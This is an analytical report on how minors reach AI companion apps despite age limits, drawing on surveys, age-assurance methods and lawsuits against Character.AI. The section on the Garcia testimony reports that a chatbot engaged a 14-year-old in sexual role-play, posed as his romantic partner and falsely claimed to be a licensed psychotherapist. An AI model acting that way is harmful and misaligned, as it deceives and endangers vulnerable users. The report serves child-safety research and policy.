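# How minors get around parental and platform limits on AI companions, and how well the limits work

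## What AI companions are and who is supposed to keep minors out

An AI companion is a chatbot marketed mainly for friendship, emotional support, romance or role-play. Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters or imitations of famous ones, is among the best known. Others include Replika, Nomi and Chai. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot also hold human-like conversations, but they are marketed for tasks and information. Many companion services bar minors (people under 18) or give them a reduced version, but some minors use the full versions anyway. For *Talking to machines* (2026), Herbert, Lister and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 on behalf of eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, and found that 8% had ever used a companion and 2% had used one whose terms admit only adults.

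The case for keeping minors out rests on what these products do in conversation. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents on media, worked with specialists from Stanford's medical school to test several companions. *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reports that testers easily drew out sexual role-play and dangerous advice. It also objects to designs that foster emotional dependence, and concludes that nobody under 18 should use such products.

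### Where companions and assistants overlap

eSafety's researchers sorted chatbots by how companies market them. That test is easy to apply but a poor guide to what a child does with the product. ChatGPT is an assistant by this test, yet 49% of the children who had used it told Herbert and colleagues that they had used it for at least one personal reason, such as advice about their health or a chat about their feelings. Character.AI blurs the line from the other side. It is a companion by its marketing, but it also offers guided stories in which the user picks what happens next, which is closer to a game than to a friendship.

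Estimates of how many minors use AI companions vary greatly with the definition. Robb and Mann's 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), found that 72% had used a companion at least once. Herbert and colleagues' figure for the same ages in Australia is 10%. Country and sampling differ too, but much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted as a companion. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of how chatbots appeal to adolescents, attributes a figure of roughly three quarters to a broad definition that counts ChatGPT or Claude as a companion whenever a young person uses it to share feelings or talk about the day.

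Legislators have begun to drop marketing as the test of what counts as an AI companion. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers any generative AI system that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) reported that this wording covers ChatGPT. New York law can therefore treat a product as a companion even if an Australian survey classes it as an assistant.

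### Three kinds of age rule

The simplest rule is to allow only adults. When Herbert and colleagues checked terms of use in March 2026, six of the eleven companions they listed by name had an 18+ rule: Chai, Chub AI, Muah AI, Nomi, Ourdream.ai and Replika. Only one of the nine assistants on their list, Claude, had such a rule.

Other companies admit teenagers to a restricted version. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the version the company launched in August 2026. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, and it applies tighter limits to subjects such as self-harm and explicit sexual content. Character.AI also ran a restricted version, with stricter filters, a narrower set of characters and a notice after an hour of use, before it closed open-ended chat (free conversation with a character) to minors.

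A company can also set a minimum age and require a parent's consent below 18. This is hard to enforce because someone has to establish both that the user is a minor and that the person who consented is the parent. One working version uses the app store. Google's developer guide *Understand age signals responses* covers supervised accounts, which are children's accounts that a parent manages. Google can tell an app whether the parent has approved or declined a significant change to it, and the app can then refuse access.

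Companies also combine a minimum age for accounts with separate limits on minors old enough to have one. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families from the Welsh government's education site, gives 16 as the minimum age for an account and describes the company's plan to limit everyone under 18 to the guided stories.

An age check can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. A minor mistaken for an adult gets the adult product whether the service is adults-only or also has a teen version. An adult mistaken for a minor is shut out of an adults-only service, but where a teen version exists, that person gets a tamer chatbot and perhaps a request for proof of age. A company with a teen version can therefore more readily treat users as minors when their age is in doubt.

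### Who can enforce a limit, and what each has to go on

Four parties can apply an age rule: the service, the app store, the device and the parent. They hold quite different information.

The service has whatever the user entered at sign-up. Once the user starts chatting, it also has the conversations, including their times, their subjects and any mention of school. No other company in the chain has this kind of evidence. However, the service cannot directly observe who is using the phone.

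The app store has the account's birth date and country, an age rating for every app, and often a payment method. It handles the download but has no part in the chats that follow. Its controls cover apps, not websites.

According to Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy*, an iPhone works out a user's age range from the birth date and country on the Apple account and the user's role in a family group. It also checks whether someone has set a Screen Time passcode, which locks a child's limits in place. This information describes the account holder, who may not be the person using the phone.

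The parent knows the child's real age, which the other three can only infer or take on trust, but often doesn't know that the child uses a companion. Herbert and colleagues found that 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant knew about it, compared with 43% of parents whose child had used a companion. Only 5% of parents had ever tried a companion, so many who saw the name of one on a screen may not have known what it was.

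In practice, each party has tended to rely on another to keep minors out. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers four companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, between July and September 2025. All four relied on app-store ratings, what users said about their age, or both. Apple's store applied its age check only where parental controls were switched on. This left enforcement to parents, who in more than half of cases did not know their child was using a companion. Çıtak (2026) has since reported that from late February Apple would block downloads of 18+ apps in Australia, Brazil and Singapore until users confirmed they were adults.

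### How a company learns a user's age

Age assurance means establishing someone's age or age range. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), divides the methods into age verification, age estimation and age inference. The standard does not cover decisions based on parental controls or parental consent, so it cannot be used to assess the parent's role.

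Self-declaration means the user states a birth date or ticks a box and nobody checks. Character.AI worked this way at the time of Hwb's guide, which warned that users could easily enter a fake age. The New York law lets a company rely on self-declaration only when the user claims to be a minor.

Age verification means checking a user's age against a document or a trusted record, such as government identification. It gives good evidence of the document owner's age. Confirming that the owner is the person who chats afterwards is a separate problem, which the standard calls binding.

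Facial age estimation uses software to estimate a person's age from a photo or video of their face, without identifying them. The estimate has a margin of error, so people slightly above or below 18 are hard to classify. Error rates differ enough between systems to need separate discussion.

Age prediction software infers a person's age from how they use an account. OpenAI uses it alongside self-declaration, placing users in ChatGPT for Teens if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Adults placed there by mistake can verify their age to leave, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

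An age signal is an age range that an app store or operating system passes to an app without sharing the user's birth date. The default ranges in Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* are 0–12, 13–15, 16–17 and 18 or over. Google began sending signals for users in Brazil in March 2026 and later for new accounts in Texas. It planned to offer them worldwide before the end of the year, according to TechRepublic's *Google Plans Global Rollout of Privacy-Focused Age Signals API* (2026). A signal's accuracy depends on the birth date used to produce it. Apple's developer guide, *Declared Age Range*, cautions that the data rests on what the user or a parent declared, though a payment card or an identity document may back it up.

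### One 15-year-old, four chances to notice

Maya, an invented example, is 15. She uses her mother's old phone, which is still signed in to her mother's app store account. She installs an AI companion whose terms require users to be at least 18, and talks to it most evenings.

Maya's mother could have noticed first, because she knows Maya's age and gave her the phone. She might have set it up as a child's device that day, or asked about the unfamiliar app a month later. But most parents in the Australian survey whose child used a companion did not know about it, and she may not know either.

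The store had no reason to block the download, because the app was for adults and the request came from an adult's account. A stricter check at download would only have confirmed that the account belonged to an adult.

The family group had no child in it and no passcode was set, so any age range the device passed to the app would have been 18 or over.

The remaining safeguard is the service itself. At sign-up it had a stated age and perhaps a signal that agreed with it. A few weeks later it also had messages about a maths teacher, a school trip and being too young to drive, which were the only evidence any company had suggesting that the stated age was false. A service that ran age prediction might have caught this. Services also differ in what they do when they find under-age users. Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi told eSafety that they permanently banned or suspended them, while Chai took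 no action.

For Maya, three of the four enforcement points (the store, the device and the age signal) relied on the same birth date, her mother's, so the four worked more like two independent safeguards. If the phone had carried Maya's own birth date, all three could have identified her as 15.

### Three ways round a limit, and the case where there is none

Maya reached the app on another person's account and device. The records can all be accurate in such a case, because the account belongs to an adult. A minor may also give a false age, but only where someone asks for it. Or a blocked minor may move to a different service, often one with fewer safeguards, which is called diversion. The service that blocked the minor has no record of this, so its figures will show the block as a success.

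A fourth situation looks the same from outside but involves no evasion. The app's terms require users to be 18 or over, but the company doesn't ask their age or doesn't act on the answer. A 14-year-old who opens such an app breaks a rule she may never have read, but she doesn't bypass any check. Much the same is true of a minor who answers every question truthfully but whom the software mistakes for an adult.

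Studies often cannot distinguish minors who got past an age check from those who never faced one. Herbert and colleagues found that 5% of Australian children had used an assistant or companion meant for adults, but said further research was needed to show whether the children had got past a check or there was none. eSafety's findings suggest that the lack of a check explains much of this use, since none of the four companion services had robust age assurance in the months before the survey. Common Sense Media wrote that testers "easily circumvented" both age gates and restrictions that existed only in the terms of service. That description is fair for the age gates, but a restriction that exists only in the terms has no barrier to circumvent.

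Minors get around age limits in different ways, and the remedies have little in common. Better facial age estimation can catch some minors who misstate their age, but it does little about borrowed accounts. It does nothing at services that have not installed it, and those services are used both by minors who were blocked elsewhere and by minors who never faced a check.

Merged figures can also show the wrong trend. Suppose that 100 minors use an adults-only companion that never asks anyone's age, so none of them is evading a check. The company then introduces an age check, 70 of them leave, and 30 stay by misstating their age or borrowing an account. The share of the service's minors who evade a check has risen from 0% to 100%, while the number of minors on the service has fallen by 70%. A survey that covered only evasion of age checks would show a new problem, while the company's count of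 minors would show a large improvement. Neither would show how many of the 70 had stopped using companions and how many had moved to another one.

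## What children and parents report in surveys

Most of what researchers know about minors' use of AI companions comes from minors' own reports. The most detailed recent survey is an Australian one by Herbert and colleagues, conducted between 2 February and 4 March 2026. Among respondents, 78% had used at least one AI assistant, and 70% had used ChatGPT. Only 8% had ever used an AI companion, and 4% had used one in the previous four weeks. Character.AI was the most popular companion, used by 5%, followed by Anima AI and Chai with 2% each.

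Companion use was already 6% at ages 10 to 12, and it was 10% at 13 to 15 and 9% at 16 to 17. It was higher among children with a diagnosed mental health condition (17%, against 7% of children without a disability) and among sexually diverse teenagers (27%, against 8% of straight teenagers), though the sexually diverse group included only 96 people.

Among children who had used an assistant or companion chatbot, 54% had used one for personal or social reasons. A third had asked what to do in some situation, a third had asked about their physical health, and 22% had talked about feelings or problems. Assistant users more often sought advice, while companion users more often sought role-play and company. Oddly, companion users were slightly less likely than assistant users to report any personal use (45% against 50%). Herbert and colleagues suggest that children may not have wanted to admit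 to it, or that the questions missed some of what they do with companions.

### Why the rates run from 2% to 72%

The 72% rate among American teenagers comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), which reports on a survey by Robb and Mann. The survey counted assistants if teenagers used them as companions. Slides by Robb give examples of such use, including chatting about your day or your interests, getting another view of a difficult situation, and role-playing with fictional characters. Tools that only answer questions did not count. A 14-year-old who once told ChatGPT about a football match would therefore count as a companion user in this survey, but as an assistant user in the Australian survey, where children picked named products from a list.

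Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. It also reports that 64% had used a chatbot of any kind, but this figure doesn't show how many had used companions, because it covers Character.AI along with ChatGPT and Copilot (Jungco, 2026, *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*).

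For the newest American survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Its examples of chatbots were all assistants, so a child who used only a companion app such as Replika might well have answered that they didn't use chatbots. Of the children who used any AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.

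The table gives these results as shares of all children in each survey. Figures that a source reports as a share of users have been converted.

| What counted | Survey | Ages and country | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot used as a companion, including ChatGPT | Common Sense Media, 2025 | 13–17, US | 72% |
| Any personal or social use of an assistant or companion | Herbert and colleagues | 10–17, Australia | about 43% |
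| Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | Common Sense Media, 2026 | 9–17, US | about 32% |
| Chatting about feelings or challenges | Herbert and colleagues | 10–17, Australia | about 17% |
| Casual conversation with a chatbot | Pew Research Center | 13–17, US | 16% |
| Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | Pew Research Center | 13–17, US | 12% |
| Any product marketed as a companion | Herbert and colleagues | 10–17, Australia | 8% |
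| A companion whose terms admit only adults | Herbert and colleagues | 10–17, Australia | 2% |

Three of the rows describe roughly the same behaviour, talking to a chatbot about how you feel, but their figures range from 12% to 32%. Wording probably explains much of the gap. "Emotional support" suggests that the child needs help, while "discussing your feelings or personal problems" could also include complaining about a teacher. The surveys also differ in country, age range and date.

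Concealment is a much weaker explanation for the gap between the top and bottom of the table. If Australian teenagers used companions, narrowly defined, as often as American teenagers did under the broad definition, about 86% of the Australian users would have had to hide it to bring the rate down from 72% to the 10% that Herbert and colleagues found for that age group. Some surely hid it, but it is very unlikely that so many did.

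Even general figures for AI use depend on definitions. Common Sense Media's 2026 figure for children who use AI is 86%, which counts reading the AI summaries above search results as use. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used "AI tools", according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*.

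The 2% figure is most relevant to whether adults-only companions keep minors out. For a law as broad as New York's, the rows nearer the top are a better guide to how many minors it affects.

### Use below the minimum age

The best evidence that children use chatbots below the minimum age is about assistants. *Me, Myself and AI research* (2025), from Internet Matters, a British charity that advises parents, found that 58% of children aged 9 to 12 used AI chatbots, although many popular ones set a minimum age of 13. Common Sense Media found the same share for that age group in the United States in 2026. OpenAI's minimum age is 13 (Axios, *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks*, 2025).

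This doesn't mean that more than half of 9- to 12-year-olds have lied about their age. As Common Sense Media points out, people can use ChatGPT without an account, in which case they don't have to give a birth date. In this age group, 47% of AI users used AI on a school computer or tablet, where the school may have chosen the tool. In much of this use, then, children probably broke a rule without getting past any check.

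### False ages and borrowed accounts

Ofcom used to estimate how many children had an online profile that made them look older than they were. It cancelled the latest round, *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, saying the method was "no longer feasible" now that its child-protection codes were in force. Britain has lost its regular measure of false-age accounts just as age checks have become more common.

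The closest recent substitute is BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17, conducted for the government in May 2026. It covers online services in general. 39% of the children said they had got past an age check at least once, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. So about three-quarters of those who had tried had succeeded at least once, though the survey doesn't show how many attempts it took.

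The most common method was posing as someone old enough, which 24% of all children had done. Of these, 45% said they had given a false birth date, or roughly 11% of all children. That probably underestimates how many had given a false age, because 8% of children chose BMG Research's catch-all answer, "another way", whose examples included a false birth date and someone else's account. The 11% also includes children who had ever given a false date, whereas Ofcom's cancelled series counted profiles that showed a false age at the time.

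A smaller survey by Internet Matters in 2026 produced a similar result. According to Newswav's *Some children are drawing on fake moustaches to bypass online age checks*, 32% of British children admitted bypassing an age check. The checks the children had recently encountered were mostly on social media and gaming platforms.

Neither British survey gives a rate for chatbots. BMG Research asked children what they had been trying to reach, and the answers included social media, games, messaging apps, shopping, adult content and forums, but there was no category for AI. Among those who had posed as someone older, social media was the most common target (41%). The results show that giving a false age online is ordinary behaviour for British teenagers, but applying the 39% to companions would be a guess, because fewer children want to use them and they often had no serious check to get past.

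Another of BMG Research's findings may apply better to AI companions. In its survey, 53% of the children had deliberately picked a website, app or game to avoid an age check, because it had no check (37%) or because its check was easy to get round (34%). A child who does this can avoid a companion with a strong check by using one that has no check. This behaviour is also the most likely to produce diversion, although BMG Research didn't ask whether a block elsewhere had prompted the choice.

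Borrowed accounts are harder to count, and none of these surveys gives a figure for children who reach a companion through a parent's account, as Maya did in the earlier example. Among American children who use AI, 26% use it on a shared family device, according to Common Sense Media, rising to 37% at ages 9 to 12. A shared tablet may have a separate profile for the child, so these figures show only an opportunity to use a parent's account. Particle.news' *UK Survey Shows Kids Bypassing Age Checks Under Online Safety Act* lists borrowed logins and other people's devices among the methods that children described to Internet Matters, but doesn't say how common each was. BMG Research included borrowed accounts in its catch-all answer.

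### How much parents know

Herbert and colleagues measured parental awareness by comparing parents' answers with their children's, and found it was 85% for assistants and 43% for companions. Parents' own experience with assistants seems to help. Where the child had used an assistant, 87% of parents who had used one themselves knew about the child's use, compared with 55% of parents who had not. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for companions because only 47 families had a parent and child who had both used one.

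That number is surprisingly high, however, given that about 160 children and 100 parents in the whole sample had used a companion. By rough arithmetic, 3 in 10 of the children who used companions had a parent who did too, compared with about 3% of the other children. Interest in companions may run in families, or some parents may have answered for their child or clicked through both halves of the survey carelessly. If the answers are accurate, much of the 43% may come from this unusual group. If all 47 of those parents knew, only about a fifth of the remaining parents did.

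The parents Pew surveyed knew less about their teenagers' use of chatbots in general than the Australian parents knew about their children's use of assistants. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *What parents say about their teen's AI use* that 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. About three in ten parents weren't sure. Because these are totals, a parent who wrongly says yes cancels out one who wrongly says no. The share of families in which parent and teenager give different answers could therefore be well above the 13-point gap between the totals.

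Parents also know about a good deal of evasion. BMG Research matched each child's answer with the parent's. In 25% of families, the child had got past a check and the parent knew the child had tried. In another 14%, the child had succeeded without the parent knowing, so parents were unaware of a little over a third of the successful cases. Most of this evasion involves social media, games and messaging, which parents may be more relaxed about than a romantic chatbot.

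One in six parents told Internet Matters that they had helped their child get past an age check, according to Newswav, and Particle.news puts the share who had allowed it at 26%. Yet only 4% of the children in BMG Research's survey said that a parent had actively helped them. The surveys covered slightly different age ranges, and a parent who entered a false birth date when setting up an account may remember this as helping, while the child may not remember it at all. Parents who know that their child has got past a check don't always object, which limits what parental controls can do in those homes.

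McClain and colleagues found that about eight in ten American parents would be comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot to search for information, but fewer than a third would be comfortable with casual conversation and only 18% with emotional support or advice. Teenagers therefore have most reason to keep quiet about using chatbots for conversation and support, the uses closest to AI companionship.

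### How far to trust the answers

All the major surveys reached most or all of their children through a parent. The Australian sample came from a commercial panel of people who had volunteered for online research, with quotas to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. These quotas can't correct for differences in temperament or family rules between parents who join such panels and those who don't. A parent who forbids chatbots, or who barely supervises the child, may also be less likely to pass on a survey about chatbots.

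SSRS recruits its panel at random, which is better in principle, but Common Sense Media reports a response rate of 4% once everyone who declined to join the panel or stay in it is counted. Weighting can make the families who responded resemble the country in income and education, but their children may still use chatbots differently from the children of the other 96%.

The parent's presence may affect children's answers more than the sampling does. Herbert and colleagues warn that children may underreport their use of companions because of the stigma, or to hide it from a parent. BMG Research matched parents' answers with their children's, which allows a rough check. In 4% of families, the parent said the child had tried to get round an age check and the child said they never had. Some of these parents will have been mistaken, but some of the children were probably hiding it. The check misses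 children who also hid the attempt from their parent.

Concealment would also make parents look better informed than they are. If a child hides a companion from both the parent and the researchers, the calculation leaves out a parent who doesn't know. If a third of companion users hid their use from everyone, the true rate of use in Australia would be 12% instead of 8%, and the share of users' parents who knew would fall from 43% to about 29%.

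The numbers are also small. The sample included about 160 companion users, so the 43% would have a margin of error of about 8 points even if the panel had been a random sample. The 2% who said they had used an adults-only companion were about 39 children, and 20 children ticking boxes at random could account for half of them. Few Australian minors reported using these products, but a later survey that found 1% or 3% would be weak evidence of a change.

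The Australian survey also can't show whether the country's codes on age-restricted material worked or failed, because its fieldwork ended five days before they took effect for AI services on 9 March 2026. It can serve as a baseline, but the figure to compare in later surveys is the 4% of children who had used a companion in the previous four weeks. Children who had used one before the codes would still count as having ever used one, however well a new check worked. Timing is a smaller problem for the 2% figure. The researchers read the terms of use in March 2026, but some children may have used the products earlier, under different terms.

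Software that records what children open doesn't rely on their memory or honesty. Ofcom has tried this with 701 British children aged 8 to 14, logging the websites and apps they used on their phones, tablets and computers. The log misses any device the family leaves out, and the sample included no one aged 15 to 17. If 2% of the children used adults-only companions, the sample would contain about 14 such users.

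### What a survey would have to ask

None of these surveys measures how often minors evade the age limits of AI companions. Herbert and colleagues counted only the use of adults-only products, and BMG Research did not include chatbots when it counted evasion. The Australian researchers came close when they asked children what they had told a chatbot. They found that 12% said they had given their birthday, but did not ask whether it was the real one.

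A direct measure would need a few questions about each companion that a child names:

- When you started using it, did anything check your age, and if so, how?
- Did it have your real age, an older age, or was the account someone else's?
- Has a chatbot app ever turned you away or stopped you chatting because of your age, and what did you do next?

The first question separates minors who got past a check from those who never met one. The second shows whether a child gave a false age, borrowed an account, or answered truthfully and got in anyway. The last question has to go to every child in the survey, including those who don't use companions. Otherwise the researchers would hear only from minors who got in and would miss those whom the check stopped or sent to another service.

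Such a survey would have to be large or carefully targeted. If 2% of children use adults-only companions, finding 400 of them takes about 20,000 interviews. It is cheaper to recruit extra users and then reduce their weight in the results, as BMG Research did with 270 children in another small group. The children should also answer in private. BMG Research reached 217 of its 785 respondents aged 16 and 17 directly instead of through a parent, and comparing two such groups would give some idea of how much a parent's involvement changes the answers. The questions should not teach children how to get round a check, and BMG Research kept some of its own vague for this reason.

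## What lawsuits and incident reports show about individual cases

Two American lawsuits against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, give dated accounts of how three children reached an AI companion, what their parents did about it and what the children did next. The surveys could not collect such accounts. Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, filed her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. In December 2024, two Texas mothers filed a *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) over a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl, whom the court papers call J.F. and B.R. Both suits also named Google and Character Technologies' two founders as defendants.

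The table below lists allegations from complaints, which are one side's opening account, written by its lawyers. Some allegations are weaker because they are made "on information and belief", meaning the family thinks they are true but can't vouch for them first-hand. The lawyers used that phrase for the date Sewell started using the app and for how long B.R. used it.

| | Sewell Setzer | J.F. | B.R. |
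|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first use | 14 | 15 | 9 |
| Age given at sign-up | Unclear | Unclear | Presumably older than 9 |
| Apple's rating for the app at that time | 12+ | 12+ | 12+ |
| What the parents knew | Not what kind of product it was | Nothing until November 2023 | Nothing until October 2024 |
| Limits before they found out | Phone taken at night and as a punishment | No social media, two hours of free screen time a day, no apps rated above 12+ | None mentioned |
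| What happened after a limit | He tried other devices and opened a new account | He said he would go back when he could | She kept seeking the app out |

### A phone taken away

Sewell's parents didn't let him use the internet until he was older, and they warned him about predatory strangers and bullying. According to Garcia's complaint, they had never heard of generative AI, and later thought such products were a kind of creative game. He started using Character.AI about two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. By May or June 2023 he was withdrawn, and by August he was in serious trouble at school. A therapist who saw him five times that winter diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI either, so the advice didn't address it.

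His parents sometimes took his phone, and he would then look for other devices in the house. At least once, he opened a new Character.AI account on his mother's computer. Even if the company had worked out from his messages on the first account that he was 14, it would have had to do so again for the second.

On 23 February 2024, after more trouble at school, his parents took his phone away, planning to keep it until May. He tried to reach the app on his mother's e-reader and her work computer. Five days later he found the phone and logged on to Character.AI, and he died that evening. His mother learned only afterwards that he had tried the other devices. She had hidden the phone because he had found it before, but she had no reason to guard the other devices because she didn't know the app was the problem.

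From late 2023, Sewell paid the $9.99 monthly subscription with a cash card he normally used for school snacks. Garcia's lawyers accused the company of creating no barrier for minors, such as asking customers to confirm they are 18 and charging them a monthly fee. They added in a footnote that they weren't calling such a barrier adequate. It probably wouldn't have stopped Sewell, who was already paying the fee and could have ticked a box to say he was 18.

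### A download limit that the app passed

J.F.'s parents had stricter rules. They banned social media, limited screen time, and set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+, a cautious setting for a boy of 15. Character.AI was rated 12+, so the controls worked as designed and still let him install it without asking his parents.

According to the Texas complaint, his behaviour changed soon afterwards. His mother searched the texts, emails and notes on his phone in September 2023 and found nothing. She took the phone again in late October, and he became violent. In early November she took it while he slept and found a message in which he urged a younger sibling to download Character.AI, with a screenshot of a chat. She did not open the app until then. She told the Washington Post that "we really didn't even know what it was", according to Newser's *Suit*.

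She had searched the places where people message each other, which made sense if she suspected a bully or a stranger. Nobody knew the app needed to be removed, so it stayed on the phone through two confiscations. He kept using it for about seven months under rules many parents would consider strict.

His parents later bought him a phone without apps and locked his tablet in a safe. The family alleges that he promised to return to Character.AI at the first chance and that he could reach it at school, but describes no occasion when he used it again. This is weaker evidence of getting around limits than the account of Sewell's attempts.

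### A nine-year-old and an unknown birth date

B.R. learned about Character.AI from an older child at an after-school group that her mother organised. She put it on her own device, "presumably registering as a user older than she was", according to the Texas complaint. The word "presumably" shows that the family's lawyers didn't know what birth date she had entered. If they guessed correctly, she is the only one of the three who got past the service's own age limit, and she did it by giving a false answer that nobody checked.

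Her mother found out after almost two years. By then Apple's rating for the app had risen to 17+, in about July 2024, so the stricter rating seems not to have ended B.R.'s use. It did stop some other children, since Garcia's complaint cites one-star reviews from users under 17 who said they had lost access. Parental controls may explain the difference, as nothing in the account of B.R.'s case suggests that her mother had switched them on.

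B.R.'s mother then limited her access to devices as much as she could. The lawsuit alleges that B.R. still sought out the app "at every opportunity", but gives no dates and doesn't say how often she succeeded.

### Mostly not evasion of an age check

The two boys were old enough for the app's store rating, and Character.AI was open to teenagers, so giving their correct ages would not have kept them out. Both families allege that their children told the chatbots they were minors. The Texas families also allege that the product did not distinguish between minors and adults while J.F. was using it. An accurate age check would therefore have changed little for either boy unless the company had also run a safer version for teenagers or closed the service to them.

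In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should require age assurance and stop companies from letting chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children. She testified that her son's chatbot had engaged in sexual role-play, presented itself as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. Age assurance would have identified him as 14, but preventing the romantic and sexual conversations would have required the second rule. She also criticised the platform for having no way to notify an adult when he wrote about suicide.

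Sewell got around a limit set by his parents. In J.F.'s case, the parents' download limit never applied to the app, and B.R. probably gave a false age. A better age check at sign-up might have kept B.R. out, but blocking J.F. would have required a different app store rating or a parent who approved every download. A control on one phone could not have been enough to stop Sewell, because Character.AI also worked in a web browser.

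None of the parents in the three cases understood what their child was using until harm had occurred. Two had set limits beforehand, but on phones, screen time or social media. Another child introduced B.R. to the app, and J.F. tried to recruit his sibling. Parents who rely on advertising or school warnings to learn about new apps may hear of them later than their children do.

Both complaints allege, in the same words, that the company "did not create any friction, or barriers to access for minors". They should count as one source on this point, because the same two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, brought both suits, and the second reuses passages from the first. The allegation is still plausible, because eSafety later found that Character.AI was still relying on self-declaration and store ratings in 2025.

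### What the company answered and what the courts decided

In January 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. The company could make this legal argument without disputing when Sewell started using its service or what age he had entered.

The judge let the case go ahead in May 2025. FIRE, a free-speech group that criticises the ruling, reports on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* says she denied the company's motion, though according to the order's title she granted part of it. At this stage an American judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling didn't settle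 how Sewell got access or what his parents knew.

On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google before trial. Duffy of CNN reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. According to the Associated Press (2026), the documents gave no terms, and judges still had to approve the agreements. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court had dismissed Garcia's case, leaving 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. In late February, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still described the settlement as pending, while lawyers argued over who should share the fees.

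A company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial even if it expects to win, so a settlement is not an admission. At least one of the families had sued less than four months before the agreement, in September 2025, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported, without having had to answer the three children's allegations at trial.

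The company's app store age rating rose in about July 2024, and according to the Texas complaint, it launched new safeguards for minors on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued. American courts generally don't accept a later improvement as proof of earlier fault, because doing so would discourage companies from making improvements. But the timing supports the complaint's narrower point that such safeguards were feasible.

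### Which facts are solid, and which records are missing

The app's 12+ store rating is the best-supported fact about access. It appears in both complaints, and Garcia and a mother who testified as Jane Doe repeated it to the Senate, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025). All of these people were suing the company, but store ratings are public, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

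Claims about what the parents knew come from the parents themselves. They had a legal interest in saying they didn't know, because knowingly allowing the app would have weakened their case. But some details make their accounts more credible. For example, J.F.'s mother searched his phone twice without opening Character.AI, which would be strange if she knew what the app was.

The most important missing details are the ages the children gave at sign-up, and the company's records would be the best place to find them. Login times could show whether and how often each child returned after a parent stepped in. The families had little of this material. Garcia testified that the company had kept her from seeing her son's last messages by calling them trade secrets, although her lawyers had reviewed them. The Texas families say they captured only a fraction of J.F.'s chats, and his mother couldn't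 check his tablet because he refused to unlock it.

Even saved chats may not show what a chatbot originally wrote, because users could edit its replies. Some of Sewell's conversations are labeled "edited", and Garcia's lawyers acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the original replies had been more or less harmful. A trial might have made the company's logs public, but the settlements make that much less likely.

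Press coverage adds little independent evidence about access. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), for example, reports B.R.'s age at first use and J.F.'s complaints about screen time, but both details come from the Texas complaint. More articles about these families would not add cases, because they would describe the same three children.

### Why three cases cannot give a rate

One well-documented case is enough to disprove a general claim. If J.F.'s family described its settings accurately, a 12+ download limit did not always keep AI companions off a child's phone. A case can also establish the order of events, which surveys rarely do. In J.F.'s case, the limit came first, then the download, then the discovery, and only then the higher rating. But such cases, however many there are, don't show how often the same thing happened to other children.

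Families who sue are unusual in at least two ways. Something terrible has usually happened to their child, and a lawyer has judged that the company may be liable. Court files leave out the mother who notices a companion app in its first week and deletes it, and the teenager who uses one for a month and gets bored. The Senate hearing was also selective. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, the children of its three parent witnesses had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using chatbots.

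This selection can make it look as if almost no parents know about their children's companion use. Herbert and colleagues found that 43% of the parents of companion users knew. Suppose the same were true in the United States, and that parents who knew prevented nine in ten severe outcomes. Parents who didn't know would then account for about 93% of the severe cases, although they were only 57% of all parents. It would be unsurprising to find that all three families in a set of three were unaware, and this would happen nearly one time in five even without selection.

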